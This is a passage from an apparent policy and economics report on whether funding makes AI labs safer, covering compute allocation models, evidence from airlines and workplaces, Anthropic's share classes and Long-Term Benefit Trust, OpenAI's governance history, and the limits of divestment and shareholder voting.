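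Research publications cover a longer period. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, used an AI model to sort the titles of 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind. Up to the end of 2025, the safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. All three had much more money by the end of the period, so more money doesn't seem to have changed the safety share in the same direction at every lab. But the measure is crude, as noted in the analysis. Anthropic may have kept doing the same amount of safety research while its product teams published more.

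The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which independent experts grade AI companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very advanced AI. The experts base their grades on what each company has published and its answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

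Labs earn higher grades on the index for their policies and openness, so a lab that spends a lot on safety but says little about it would score badly. Still, the grades don't follow wealth, since Meta had far more income of its own than Anthropic or OpenAI and scored well below both. With so few companies, other differences could easily explain this, such as the concern about safety that led Anthropic's founders to start the company.

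### Who should give up computing power for safety

A lab could get the chips for more safety research by taking them from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two. Its model uses the same 18-month takeoff period as Gan's race model and the same starting split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. The 5 percent is an assumption, so its closeness to Anthropic's 6 percent doesn't confirm anything, particularly because Anthropic's figure is a share of research computing only.

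In the model, a regulator wants to lower the chance of catastrophe but limits how much customers may lose. If the chips for safety research come from customers, they get less service in the meantime, but the lab's models arrive on the same dates as before. If the chips come from capability research, progress slows, and each percentage point taken delays the end of the takeoff by about three days. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also means more months of running models that are already dangerous. The extra time matters more, so chips taken from capability research lower the total danger 25 percent more than chips taken from customers.

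That delay also hurts customers, because they get better models later and may wait longer for the chips used in capability research. Once the takeoff ends, the lab no longer needs computing power for that research. If all of it can serve customers, their share jumps to 95 percent, so postponing the jump loses them a lot of service. In that case, taking chips from capability research lowers the danger by about a quarter less per unit of lost service than taking them from customers. If none of the freed chips can serve customers, taking chips from research lowers the danger by about a third more per unit than taking them from customers.

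The break-even point in the baseline is 63.5 percent. If customers can use more than that share of the chips after the takeoff, they should fund the extra safety work. If they can use less, capability research should contribute as well. Changing the assumptions can move this threshold a long way:

| Assumption in Gan's model | Threshold | Cheaper source if customers can use all the freed chips | Cheaper source if they can use none |
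|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5% | Customers | Capability research |
| Capability research starts with 65% of computing power | 97.4% | Capability research | Capability research |
| Capability research starts with 35% | 46.6% | Customers | Customers |
| Customers' losses grow faster as their share shrinks | 239.9% | Capability research | Capability research |
| Customers' losses grow more slowly | 42.9% | Customers | Customers |
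| Regulator accepts three times the loss of service | 106.5% | Capability research | Capability research |

A threshold above 100 percent means that capability research is the cheaper source however many chips customers could use.

Gan's model suggests that extra money at Anthropic in 2026 goes to capability research. This result holds whenever such research takes more than 64 percent of a lab's computing power, and at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. That 73 percent includes free users and internal tools, however, so the research share could be below 64 percent. Other labs may differ. Epoch AI estimates that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, but only about half in 2025.

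More safety work lowers the risk considerably in the model. With the regulator's normal limit on lost service, customers can fund a rise in the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent, which cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Doing more of the safety work early, when the most danger remains, cuts it to 51 percent instead. If the starting probability is 25 percent, doing more of the work early cuts it to 14 percent. These results depend partly on the AI Futures Project's judgment that requiring labs to present a safety case, a reasoned argument that a model is safe, would lower the probability from 75 to 40 percent. They also depend on Gan's choice to treat that rule as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff.

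Whether more money makes a lab safer depends on whether safety knowledge grows with the amount of computing power devoted to safety or only with safety's share of the total. In Gan's baseline, only the share matters, so a lab that doubles its chips and keeps safety at 5 percent learns no more quickly about safety. Gan also tries a version in which the amount matters. The lab's chips multiply eightfold during the takeoff, and with safety's share still at 5 percent throughout, the probability of catastrophe is 59 percent, compared with 75 percent in the baseline. In that version, the growth that investors pay for makes the lab somewhat safer even if its priorities never change. But the same growth also speeds up capability research, and the comparison holds the pace of that research fixed.

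Gan's assumptions also suggest that Anthropic could do much more safety research without new money. Doubling the safety share of its research computing from 6 to 12 percent would leave 88 percent for everything else instead of 94. If research speed is proportional to the square root of computing power, as in the model, capability research would slow by only about 3 percent.

### What other industries show

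Economists have studied the link between finance and safety in industries where accidents are common enough to count. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower operating margins had higher accident rates the following year, and the link was strongest among smaller airlines. Filer and Golbe (2003) found that workplaces were also less safe at companies with low margins.

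Badly run companies might both lose money and have more accidents, so a link between the two doesn't prove that a shortage of money causes accidents. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) therefore looked at changes in cash that had little to do with how well a workplace was run. For example, a temporary tax break in 2004 let American companies bring foreign profits home cheaply, and some companies happened to have large debts due just as the financial crisis began. Injury rates fell after companies gained cash and rose after they lost it. They were also higher at companies with more debt. Together, these results make a fairly strong case that companies short of cash spend less on safety.

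Companies with enough cash may also save on safety if they have a target to meet. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injury rates at American companies whose profits just met or slightly beat analysts' forecasts with those at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. About one worker in 24 was injured each year in the first group and one in 27 in the second, a difference of roughly an eighth. Companies in the first group had given workers heavier workloads and cut spending that managers can easily postpone. The difference in injury rates was smaller where trade unions were stronger and where injuries raised a company's insurance premiums more.

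Private equity buyouts help separate the effect of debt from that of short-term market pressure, because they usually add debt but free managers from quarterly forecasts. According to *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021), injury rates fell by 11 to 15 percent after buyouts of listed American companies, and stayed lower. If debt were the only influence, injury rates should have risen. Relief from the stock market's short-term demands is a plausible explanation for the fall, though new owners may also manage factories better.

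Private equity had the opposite effect in nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that it raised the death rate of short-stay patients by about a tenth. Injured workers cost a factory money through lost production and insurance, so an owner who wants profit has a reason to prevent injuries. A nursing home may lose little money when a frail patient dies early, since families can rarely tell whether better care would have helped. More attentive owners seem to reduce the harms that cost them money, which may not include the worst ones.

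### Whether labs fit the pattern

Anthropic had almost $147 billion in cash, investments and unused credit before its flotation. It could pay for any safety programme that anyone has proposed, so it is not short of cash as Rose's weaker airlines were. OpenAI depends more on its next funding round, so it is more like the companies in Cohn and Wardlaw's study. If its investors became nervous, safety work with no commercial use would be among the easiest to postpone.

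Pressure to hit targets probably matters more for both labs. Injuries fell after buyouts took companies private, but Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction by floating, and now has to report to the stock market every quarter. Its founders hold a majority of the votes, which protects them from being replaced, but a bad quarter would still lower the value of the staff's shares. Safety work also uses chips that could serve paying customers. On the rough figures above, moving all of Anthropic's safety computing to those customers would increase their supply by about a sixth. Capability research uses far more chips, but a lab in a race will be reluctant to divert them.

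A model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric, described in the insurance article, helps explain why a large bank balance may not relieve this pressure. In the model, a company that sees an accident as the most likely cause of its ruin may take more care than is worthwhile for society, while one that sees poor profits as the more likely cause takes too little. A frontier lab probably worries more about falling behind its rivals than about a huge damages claim, and more money doesn't change that if its rivals have raised as much.

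AI labs differ most from airlines and factories in who gets hurt. The worst harms from AI would fall mostly on people who never did business with the lab, whereas passengers can choose another airline after a crash and injured workers cost their employer money. Oil drilling is a closer comparison, since abandoned wells pollute other people's water. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas rule requiring drillers to show they could pay for environmental damage. About 6 percent of producers left the market at once, mainly small companies with poor environmental records, and pollution fell sharply. The drillers had been less careful while bankruptcy protected them from the cost. A similar rule for labs would be harder to design, because no insurer could cover $10 trillion of damage.

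These comparisons suggest that more money would probably improve safety somewhat at a lab that is short of it, mostly the kind of safety that customers notice. At a lab that already has plenty, another funding round seems likely to improve safety less than a less demanding growth target or greater liability for harm to outsiders. The evidence is indirect, and workplace injuries happen often enough for managers to learn from them, whereas a lab might neglect a rare danger for ten years without any visible result.

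Researchers could soon test the claim if labs published how they divide their computing power every two weeks. They could check whether the safety share falls just before a product launch or the end of a quarter, and whether it recovers after a funding round. A drop before quarterly results at Anthropic, but not at labs that don't report to the stock market, would resemble what Caskey and Ozel found. If the share instead rose whenever cash came in, money would look like the main constraint.

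## Which powers investors have over an AI lab

A rich lab won't necessarily spend more on safety, so a funder who wants it to may have to set a safety condition. This is a safety measure that the funder requires in return for its money, its vote or what it supplies. For example, a fund might invest $5 billion only if the lab gives outside experts four weeks to test each new model before release.

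To impose such a condition, the funder needs a right it can use against the lab, or something it can credibly threaten to withhold. Someone must also be able to check whether the lab complies, and the lab must not be able to get the same money, votes or chips easily elsewhere.

A leading lab in 2026 can usually find another investor. Suppose the fund offers its $5 billion at a pre-money valuation of $900 billion, while a fund with no conditions offers the same sum at $880 billion. If the lab takes the second offer, it sells 0.565 percent of itself instead of 0.552 percent, which costs its existing owners about $110 million. The lab should therefore refuse any condition that it expects to cost more than that. The earlier estimate was that a six-week delay would lower Anthropic's value by $15 billion. At that rate, four weeks of testing could cost about $10 billion if it delayed every future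 sale by four weeks, so a fund could win such a condition only if it were almost irreplaceable.

### How venture contracts divide control

Kaplan and Strömberg (2003), in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, studied 213 investments by 14 venture firms in 119 young companies. The contracts set profits, votes, board seats and the right to be repaid first separately, so investors could get a lot of one and little of another. In most deals neither the founders nor the investors had a majority on the board.

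Many of these rights depended on the company's results. Investors took full control if the company did badly, and founders gained more control as results improved. If the company did very well, investors kept their share of the profits but gave up most of their control. Contracts could also release money in stages, as the company met financial or technical targets such as the approval of a new drug.

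If AI labs follow this pattern, investors have the least control over the most successful labs, which are also the most able to build dangerous models. Anthropic fits the pattern well. Before its IPO, the company asked its shareholders to give the seven co-founders voting control of most corporate matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The co-founders got that control.

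Investors in technology companies are used to being asked to accept weaker voting rights. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of share. Ritter also found that shares in such companies had done better than comparable shares over their first three years, so investors have had little financial reason to insist on votes.

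Drug approval is a convenient target for a contract because a regulator decides whether the company has met it. Nobody licenses frontier models this way, so a funder who wants a safety target has to choose who decides whether the lab has met it. Microsoft and OpenAI made a similar choice about AGI in October 2025. They agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have built it, because a lot of money depended on the answer.

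Venture investors have more formal power at younger labs. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, for example, sat on the boards of four AI start-ups, including Mistral (Adekoya, 2025). Few venture firms have a public policy on AI safety, according to the same source, a literature review written for a research fellowship. Investors at these labs could often press for a safety condition, but few seem to want one.

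### Who has a vote at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October version of its prospectus, sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
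| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mostly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects the other three, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The founders' 50.1 percent of the votes decides the general vote, and any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast it, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). If most of them can't agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders' 50.1 percent lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. New share sales don't dilute it, and a founder can give away almost all of his or her other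 shares without losing a say in how it is cast.

Outside investors used to have a little more power. Until the flotation, preferred shareholders elected one director, Yasmin Razavi, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post on the earlier charter. Public shareholders now vote on three seats instead of one, but the founders can outvote them on all three.

If Amazon or Google sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares become Class A and the buyer can vote them, but those votes count only as part of the public's 49.9 percent.

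Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its owners' profits against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Under Delaware law, shareholders with $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can sue if they think its directors have failed to strike this balance, a right that customers and the general public lack. A small fund could easily afford a stake that size, but it would probably lose the suit, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision and had no personal interest in it.

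### Who could order or stop a slowdown

| Who | Could order a slowdown? | Could stop one? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's executives | Yes, unless the board objects | Yes, unless the board insists |
| A majority of the board | Yes | Yes |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only through the directors it elects | Only through the directors it elects |
| The co-founders as shareholders | Not without the board | Perhaps, if employees vote with them against the trust |
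| Public shareholders | No | No, but they can sell their shares |
| Strategic partners | Not by voting, but they could hold back chips or promised money | Not by voting, but they could make it expensive |

The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, says that the trust can block major decisions, but given the trustees' limited authority, this probably means through the trust's directors. The trust gets advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives its directors time to intervene.

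In early October, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, so its directors held three of the six filled seats. The charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie, so the trust had to fill its vacancy before its directors could outvote the rest of the board.

The founders' control of Anthropic will end when their special share lapses. The board will then split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Public shareholders could then elect directors, but not replace them all at once. The trust would still choose the majority, and its share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

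### The dispute over Anthropic's trust

Critics doubt that the trust could defy the people who own or run the company. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 forum post, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. Anthropic had not published the rules for doing so or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

The charter protects the trust better than this critic had feared. According to a follow-up post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Anthropic can't take away the trust's powers as long as the Class T stock exists, and the stock exists until the trust agrees to convert it. A forum author, loops, found no way around this in the 2026 charter either. Any power to dissolve the trust must therefore be in the trust's agreement, which was still unpublished in early October.

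Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think a power to dissolve Anthropic's trust makes it work better (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Before the flotation, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors. Fried expects trustees who know this to push the company in their direction without going too far.

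Fried and Reiter use Ben & Jerry's as a warning. The ice cream company's independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, to protect a social mission. In 2021 they refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Their decision hurt Unilever, which lost billions in market value in the following months, but Unilever then overrode them and gave the partner permanent rights.

Going public seems to have changed who could remove Anthropic's trustees. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Investors who want Anthropic to move faster would then have to persuade the founders first, which makes it easier for the company to slow down. But the change also weakens the trust in a dispute with the founders if they want to move faster.

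Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the trust as outside lawyers, defend it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) as a way to give experts in AI and ethics real power over the board. Anthropic says the trustees own none of its shares and are independent of management and investors, and it repeated this when the former central banker Ben Bernanke joined in July (Anthropic, 2026). The other trustees in October came from global health, national security and physics. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, with no special focus on AI safety.

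The trustees' independence from management is harder to judge. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive. The trustees choose their own successors, but they must first notify a board committee that includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. A trustee who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason to avoid a fight with its leaders, though none of this shows that any trustee has been lenient with the company.

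### Money that arrives in stages

A supplier without votes can still attach conditions to money it hasn't yet paid. The chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as the delivery and deployment of its chips reached certain milestones. Google offered another $20 billion, also with conditions. Zinner explains that the two companies paid half of each amount, $12.5 billion in total, when Anthropic went public. Anthropic no longer has to meet any conditions to get that money, but the other half is still unpaid.

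The known conditions mostly serve the funder's business. AMD's condition encourages Anthropic to use AMD's chips. Amazon will pay OpenAI most of the money it promised only after OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone. None of the known conditions concerns safety, but most funding agreements are private, so some may contain undisclosed safety conditions.

A safety condition could take the same form. Google might divide its remaining $10 billion into ten payments and make each one only after an outside evaluator confirms that Anthropic's latest model has passed certain tests. The evaluator's report would make the condition easy to check. But each payment would be less than 1 percent of the $117 billion Anthropic expects to keep from its IPO, so Anthropic could do without one if the tests delayed an important model.

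Computing power is harder to replace than cash, because a lab can't find another $15 billion of chips a year at short notice. But most of Anthropic's suppliers have already signed contracts, and a supplier that stopped deliveries to demand more safety would probably breach its contract. It would also hurt itself. Amazon, for example, would lose revenue from a very large customer, and its stake in Anthropic would lose value if the lab ran short of chips. Suppliers therefore have the most influence before they sign the next contract.

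SpaceX is an exception, because the 90-day exit in its May 2026 terms would let it threaten to cut off supply without breaking its contract. But Anthropic would have good reason to suspect that a demand from SpaceX to slow down served xAI's interests. Zinner stresses that no supplier is known to have used its contract rights to pressure Anthropic.

### OpenAI from 2017 to 2025

One of OpenAI's early funders used money to get a say over safety. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about the risks of AI, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board. The grant mattered to OpenAI, which was then a small non-profit. But a board seat gives a funder influence only while its representative holds it, and Karnofsky left in 2021. Open Philanthropy also did not set a safety standard that an outsider could check.

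By 2023 Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI's commercial subsidiary, but the directors of OpenAI's non-profit still controlled it. On November 17 that year, they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. By Gioino's account, nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

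The employees had money at stake too. The venture firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without Altman. OpenAI also ran its models on Microsoft's computers. The funders had power without votes because the staff could leave and OpenAI could not function without its staff.

Anthropic's trust could face the same staff opposition as OpenAI's board if its directors ordered a long slowdown against the founders' wishes. But the OpenAI crisis is weak evidence of how staff would react to a slowdown with clear reasons. OpenAI's directors said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, so employees had little reason to side with them. In 2026 many lab employees publicly supported tools for slowing the whole industry.

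OpenAI's investors later used staged funding to change the company's structure. In March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced that a $40 billion funding round could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. SoftBank could withhold the money, anyone could check whether OpenAI had restructured, and few other investors could have supplied the missing $20 billion. A safety condition needs only these same three features, but SoftBank's condition concerned the investors' rights as owners.

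The restructuring also needed the approval of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the assets of charities in their states. The investors' deadline gave these officials more leverage, because a long dispute could have cost OpenAI $20 billion. They approved the change in October 2025 on several conditions, including safety conditions of a kind that OpenAI's investors had not asked for. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the new public benefit corporation. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model, and on safety questions the directors must put the company's mission before shareholders' profits.

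Fried doubts that these conditions will hold back OpenAI's leaders. Nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the company's board, and Fried says that Altman chose the current directors. He also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if its structure made going public difficult. The safety committee's veto is stronger than any right OpenAI's investors are known to have, but it can only restrain the company if the committee's members are willing to use it against their colleagues.

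Other labs don't have guardians of this kind. Neither Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence nor Murati's Thinking Machines Lab adopted them, although both founders were at OpenAI during its crisis. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk has long controlled a majority at SpaceX, which owns xAI. An outside investor who wants a safety condition at either company therefore has to persuade Zuckerberg or Musk.

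### Whether investors can force a lab to race

Over many years, investors would probably punish a lab that put safety before profit, as people often say when they explain the race between labs. Companies that ignore profit tend to run out of money, and founders who promise to ignore it may never raise any. But these pressures affect the average company over a long period, and investors often fail to control a particular company's decisions. For example, they failed to stop the cryptocurrency exchange FTX from ruining itself in 2022.

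Investors' power over the next training run is therefore easy to exaggerate. Anthropic's shareholders couldn't have voted down the November 2026 delay, and OpenAI slowed its development in August 2026 even though it still needed investors' money. But both slowdowns were short, so investors had little reason to fight them.

A slowdown of several years would give investors more influence, because Anthropic has computing bills to pay and OpenAI needs new funding. Investors wouldn't need to order a lab to speed up, since its leaders could foresee the shortage of money and speed up to avoid it. The leaders might also want to go fast for their own reasons and use investors as an excuse.

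Investors probably have the most influence when they decide which labs to fund. They can back founders who already want to move quickly, rather than force a lab to speed up. But a funder who chooses a lab for its caution may not keep any influence over it. FTX bought a stake in Anthropic in 2021, when FTX's founder was giving money to research on AI risk. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sold the stake, about 8 percent of the company, in 2024 for $884 million, according to Augment. It went to institutional buyers, who did not have to share the founder's interest in safety.

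### Investors' political spending

Investors can also influence labs through the law, even without votes or board seats at any lab. Adekoya recounts that Andreessen Horowitz and leaders of OpenAI set up Leading the Future, a political group that opposes restrictive AI laws. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation.

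Investors with large stakes have more reason to spend money on fighting regulation. Suppose a safety law would cut the value of a $965 billion lab by 1 percent, or $9.65 billion. A fund that owns 1 percent of the lab would lose about $97 million, so it could sensibly spend millions of dollars to defeat the law. A saver with $10,000 of shares would lose $100 and would probably do nothing. When a few funds own large stakes, they have the money and the motive to campaign, while each person the law would protect has less to gain from organising.

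Investors can also influence every lab at once through political spending, because a law can bind all of them. A safety condition in a single contract slows one lab and may help its rivals, so an investor with stakes in several labs could prefer a law. But Marc Andreessen, whose firm has backed OpenAI, Mistral and Safe Superintelligence, has described safety regulation as negative, risk-averse thinking. A fund that sees little danger would see no reason to support such a law, even if it had stakes in many labs.

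### When a few funders meet a lab with many offers

Concentration makes it easier for funders to agree on a safety condition. Suppose a lab wants $65 billion and has offers of $100 billion. If five funders offer $20 billion each, any two of them can leave the lab short by refusing to invest without the condition. If a hundred funders offer $1 billion each, it takes 36 of them to do the same.

A popular lab can resist pressure even from a small group of funders. If the same five funders offered $40 billion each, the lab would have $200 billion on offer and would run short only if four of them refused. Each funder would also be tempted to invest when others refused, because a lab with fewer offers may have to sell its shares at a lower price. And if the funders agreed to refuse, they could face an antitrust claim like the one against BlackRock and the other fund managers.

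Anthropic has shown that a lab with plenty of other customers can refuse the American government. The government wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the department's decision in September. Two months later Anthropic still held the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic used its independence to refuse terms it considered less safe, but the same independence would let it refuse a funder who wanted more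 safety than it did.

Funders have a better chance of influencing a lab that needs their money, such as OpenAI. Until it goes public, a few very large investors can negotiate terms with it privately. Most investors who buy shares in an IPO can't negotiate terms, and shareholders who want a listed company to do more on safety usually have to ask publicly.

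## Whether shareholder pressure changes what companies do

A shareholder who wants a listed company to be more careful can sell the shares, vote and file proposals at the annual meeting, or talk privately with management. Shareholders can sell without anyone else's agreement, but selling probably has the least effect. Votes and private talks have sometimes changed what companies do, mostly when the change also suited the company's business.

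### Selling or refusing to buy

When someone sells Alphabet shares on the stock exchange, the buyer pays the seller, and Alphabet has as much cash as before. But if enough people sell, the share price falls and the company has to offer investors a higher return to raise new money. When that return, called the cost of capital, rises, some projects stop being worth doing.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimate how much divestment (selling shares for ethical reasons) raises the cost of capital:

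increase ≈ M × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

M is the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, V is the shunned companies' fraction of the stock market, and γ is the fraction of wealth held by investors who shun them. The correlation ρ measures how closely the shunned shares move with the rest of the market. If they move together, other investors will readily swap one for the other, so they will buy whatever the divesters sell after only a tiny price cut.

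Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that when 2 percent of investors divest, the cost of capital for the companies they avoid rises by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. If a third of all investors divested, it would rise by 10.6 basis points. They think investors holding over 80 percent of the market would have to divest to have a significant effect. Share prices also barely moved when companies joined or left a well-known index of socially responsible companies.

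The same formula suggests that a boycott would have cost Anthropic little in May 2026. If investors had wanted a return of 15.106 percent a year for five years instead of 15 percent, the company would have been worth about 0.5 percent less, or $4 billion. A six-week delay would have cost $15 billion on the earlier assumptions, so a lab that cared only about its value would choose the boycott over the delay. The boycott's effect would be larger if AI shares moved less closely with the rest of the market.

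Refusing to buy new shares is more direct, because the money would have gone to the company. But Berk and van Binsbergen argue that other investors will supply the money if the project is profitable, as they did for the leading labs in 2026. Berk and van Binsbergen recommend paying for valuable projects that lose money, because nobody else will fund them. For example, a fund could pay for outside testing that a lab would otherwise skip.

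Divestment may even backfire if it does raise companies' cost of capital. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) finds that polluting companies pollute more when their cost of capital rises, while clean companies barely change. An earlier version compares Travelers, an insurer, with Martin Marietta, a building materials supplier that emits about 1,000 times as much carbon per dollar of revenue. Cheaper capital can't reduce Travelers' emissions much because they are already so low. Martin Marietta had been investing in cleaner cement production and might have to stop if capital became harder to raise.

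Clean projects tend to pay off later than dirty ones, so a higher cost of capital reduces their value more. Suppose a dirty project pays $100 next year and a clean one, for the same outlay, pays $130 in three years. At a cost of capital of 5 percent, the clean project is worth $112 today and the dirty one $95. At 15 percent, the clean project is worth $85 and the dirty one $87. Much safety research also brings returns late, if at all, so a lab short of money might drop it and release models sooner. This fits the earlier evidence that workplaces became more dangerous when companies ran short of cash. Hartzmark and Shue accept that a large enough increase in the cost of capital would close polluting companies, and people who want frontier labs to shut down might hope it would do the same to them.

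Economists disagree about how much divestment has raised the cost of capital. Hartzmark and Shue cite research in which managers of polluting companies thought their cost of capital had risen by 2.6 percentage points relative to clean companies between 2016 and 2021. That is almost 600 times Berk and van Binsbergen's main estimate, although the managers may also have been worried about future climate laws. Neither figure makes a good case for selling shares, because selling achieves nothing if the effect is tiny and may push companies towards quick profits if it is large.

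### Why a vote can achieve more than a sale

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling shares with voting them, in a model where each company can pay to avoid harming outsiders. One example is the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have burned a toxic waste for $19 million but instead released it into the Ohio River, causing an estimated $350 million in harm.

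If shareholders had voted on burning the waste, someone with $500,000 spread across the whole stock market would have lost 19 cents from it. Anyone who cared even slightly about other people would have voted for it. The Bronfman family, which owned about 20 percent of DuPont, would have lost $3.8 million. The family would have voted to burn the waste only if it valued a dollar for other people at more than about one cent of its own money. (Broccardo and colleagues have no evidence that the family took part in the real decision.)

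Selling shares requires much more generosity than voting. If every company faced DuPont's choice, nobody in the model would divest unless some investors valued a dollar of benefit to others at 4 cents or more of their own money. Those who sell give up profits, and selfish investors buy much of what they sell. When a majority votes to accept a cost, all shareholders share it.

A few large funds can agree on a safety condition more easily than a million savers can, but each fund would also lose more money by imposing it.

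Voting works better than selling shares in the model partly because the model assumes that the vote is binding, that everyone knows the costs and the harm, and that most shareholders care at least a little about others. If most care only about money, voting achieves nothing and selling may achieve slightly more. In the United States, shareholder proposals usually only advise the board. Broccardo and colleagues also point out that founders who expect this kind of pressure can protect themselves with special share classes before it starts. Anthropic's founders protected themselves in this way.

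A public campaign to sell shares may still change opinions, since newspapers can report each famous institution that joins. Broccardo and colleagues add that when skilled workers are scarce, refusing to work for a company can be more effective than refusing to buy its products. The labs compete for a few thousand skilled workers, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision within days by threatening to leave.

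### What private talks achieve

The best evidence on private talks comes from a study of one large investor that pressed 613 listed American companies on environmental, social and governance questions between 1999 and 2009. *Active Ownership* (Karakaş 2015) summarizes the study, which Karakaş wrote with Elroy Dimson and Xi Li. The study covers 2,152 attempts, each a series of contacts with one company about one issue. Companies made the requested change in 18 percent of these attempts, and half of the successes took a year or less.

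Environmental and social requests succeeded 13 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for requests about corporate governance. They succeeded more often when the company had a reputation to protect and could afford the change, and when other investors joined in. A leading lab with a consumer product fits the first two conditions fairly well.

In the year after the first contact in these talks, the companies' shares did 2.3 percent better than those of companies of similar size, and 7.1 percent better if the company agreed to the change. The talks may have raised share prices, or companies may have agreed mostly to changes that were good for business anyway. The study is therefore weak evidence that an investor could persuade a lab to delay a profitable model. A year is also a long time for labs that release new models every few months.

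### The ExxonMobil campaign

In May 2021, the hedge fund Engine No. 1 defeated the management of ExxonMobil, the largest American oil company, in a board election. Shareholders elected three of the fund's four nominees to the 12-member board. The fund had started the previous December and owned 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil, according to CHEManager's *Activist Investor Wins Seats on ExxonMobil Board* (2021). It argued, largely on financial grounds, that Exxon had performed badly and had no credible plan for making money as the world used less oil.

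Exxon made concessions before the vote. Fortune (2021) reported that the company had added three directors since January and set up a low-carbon business with $3 billion to invest by 2025. Exxon acknowledged choosing the new directors in response to shareholder pressure, so the threat of losing a vote had some effect of its own.

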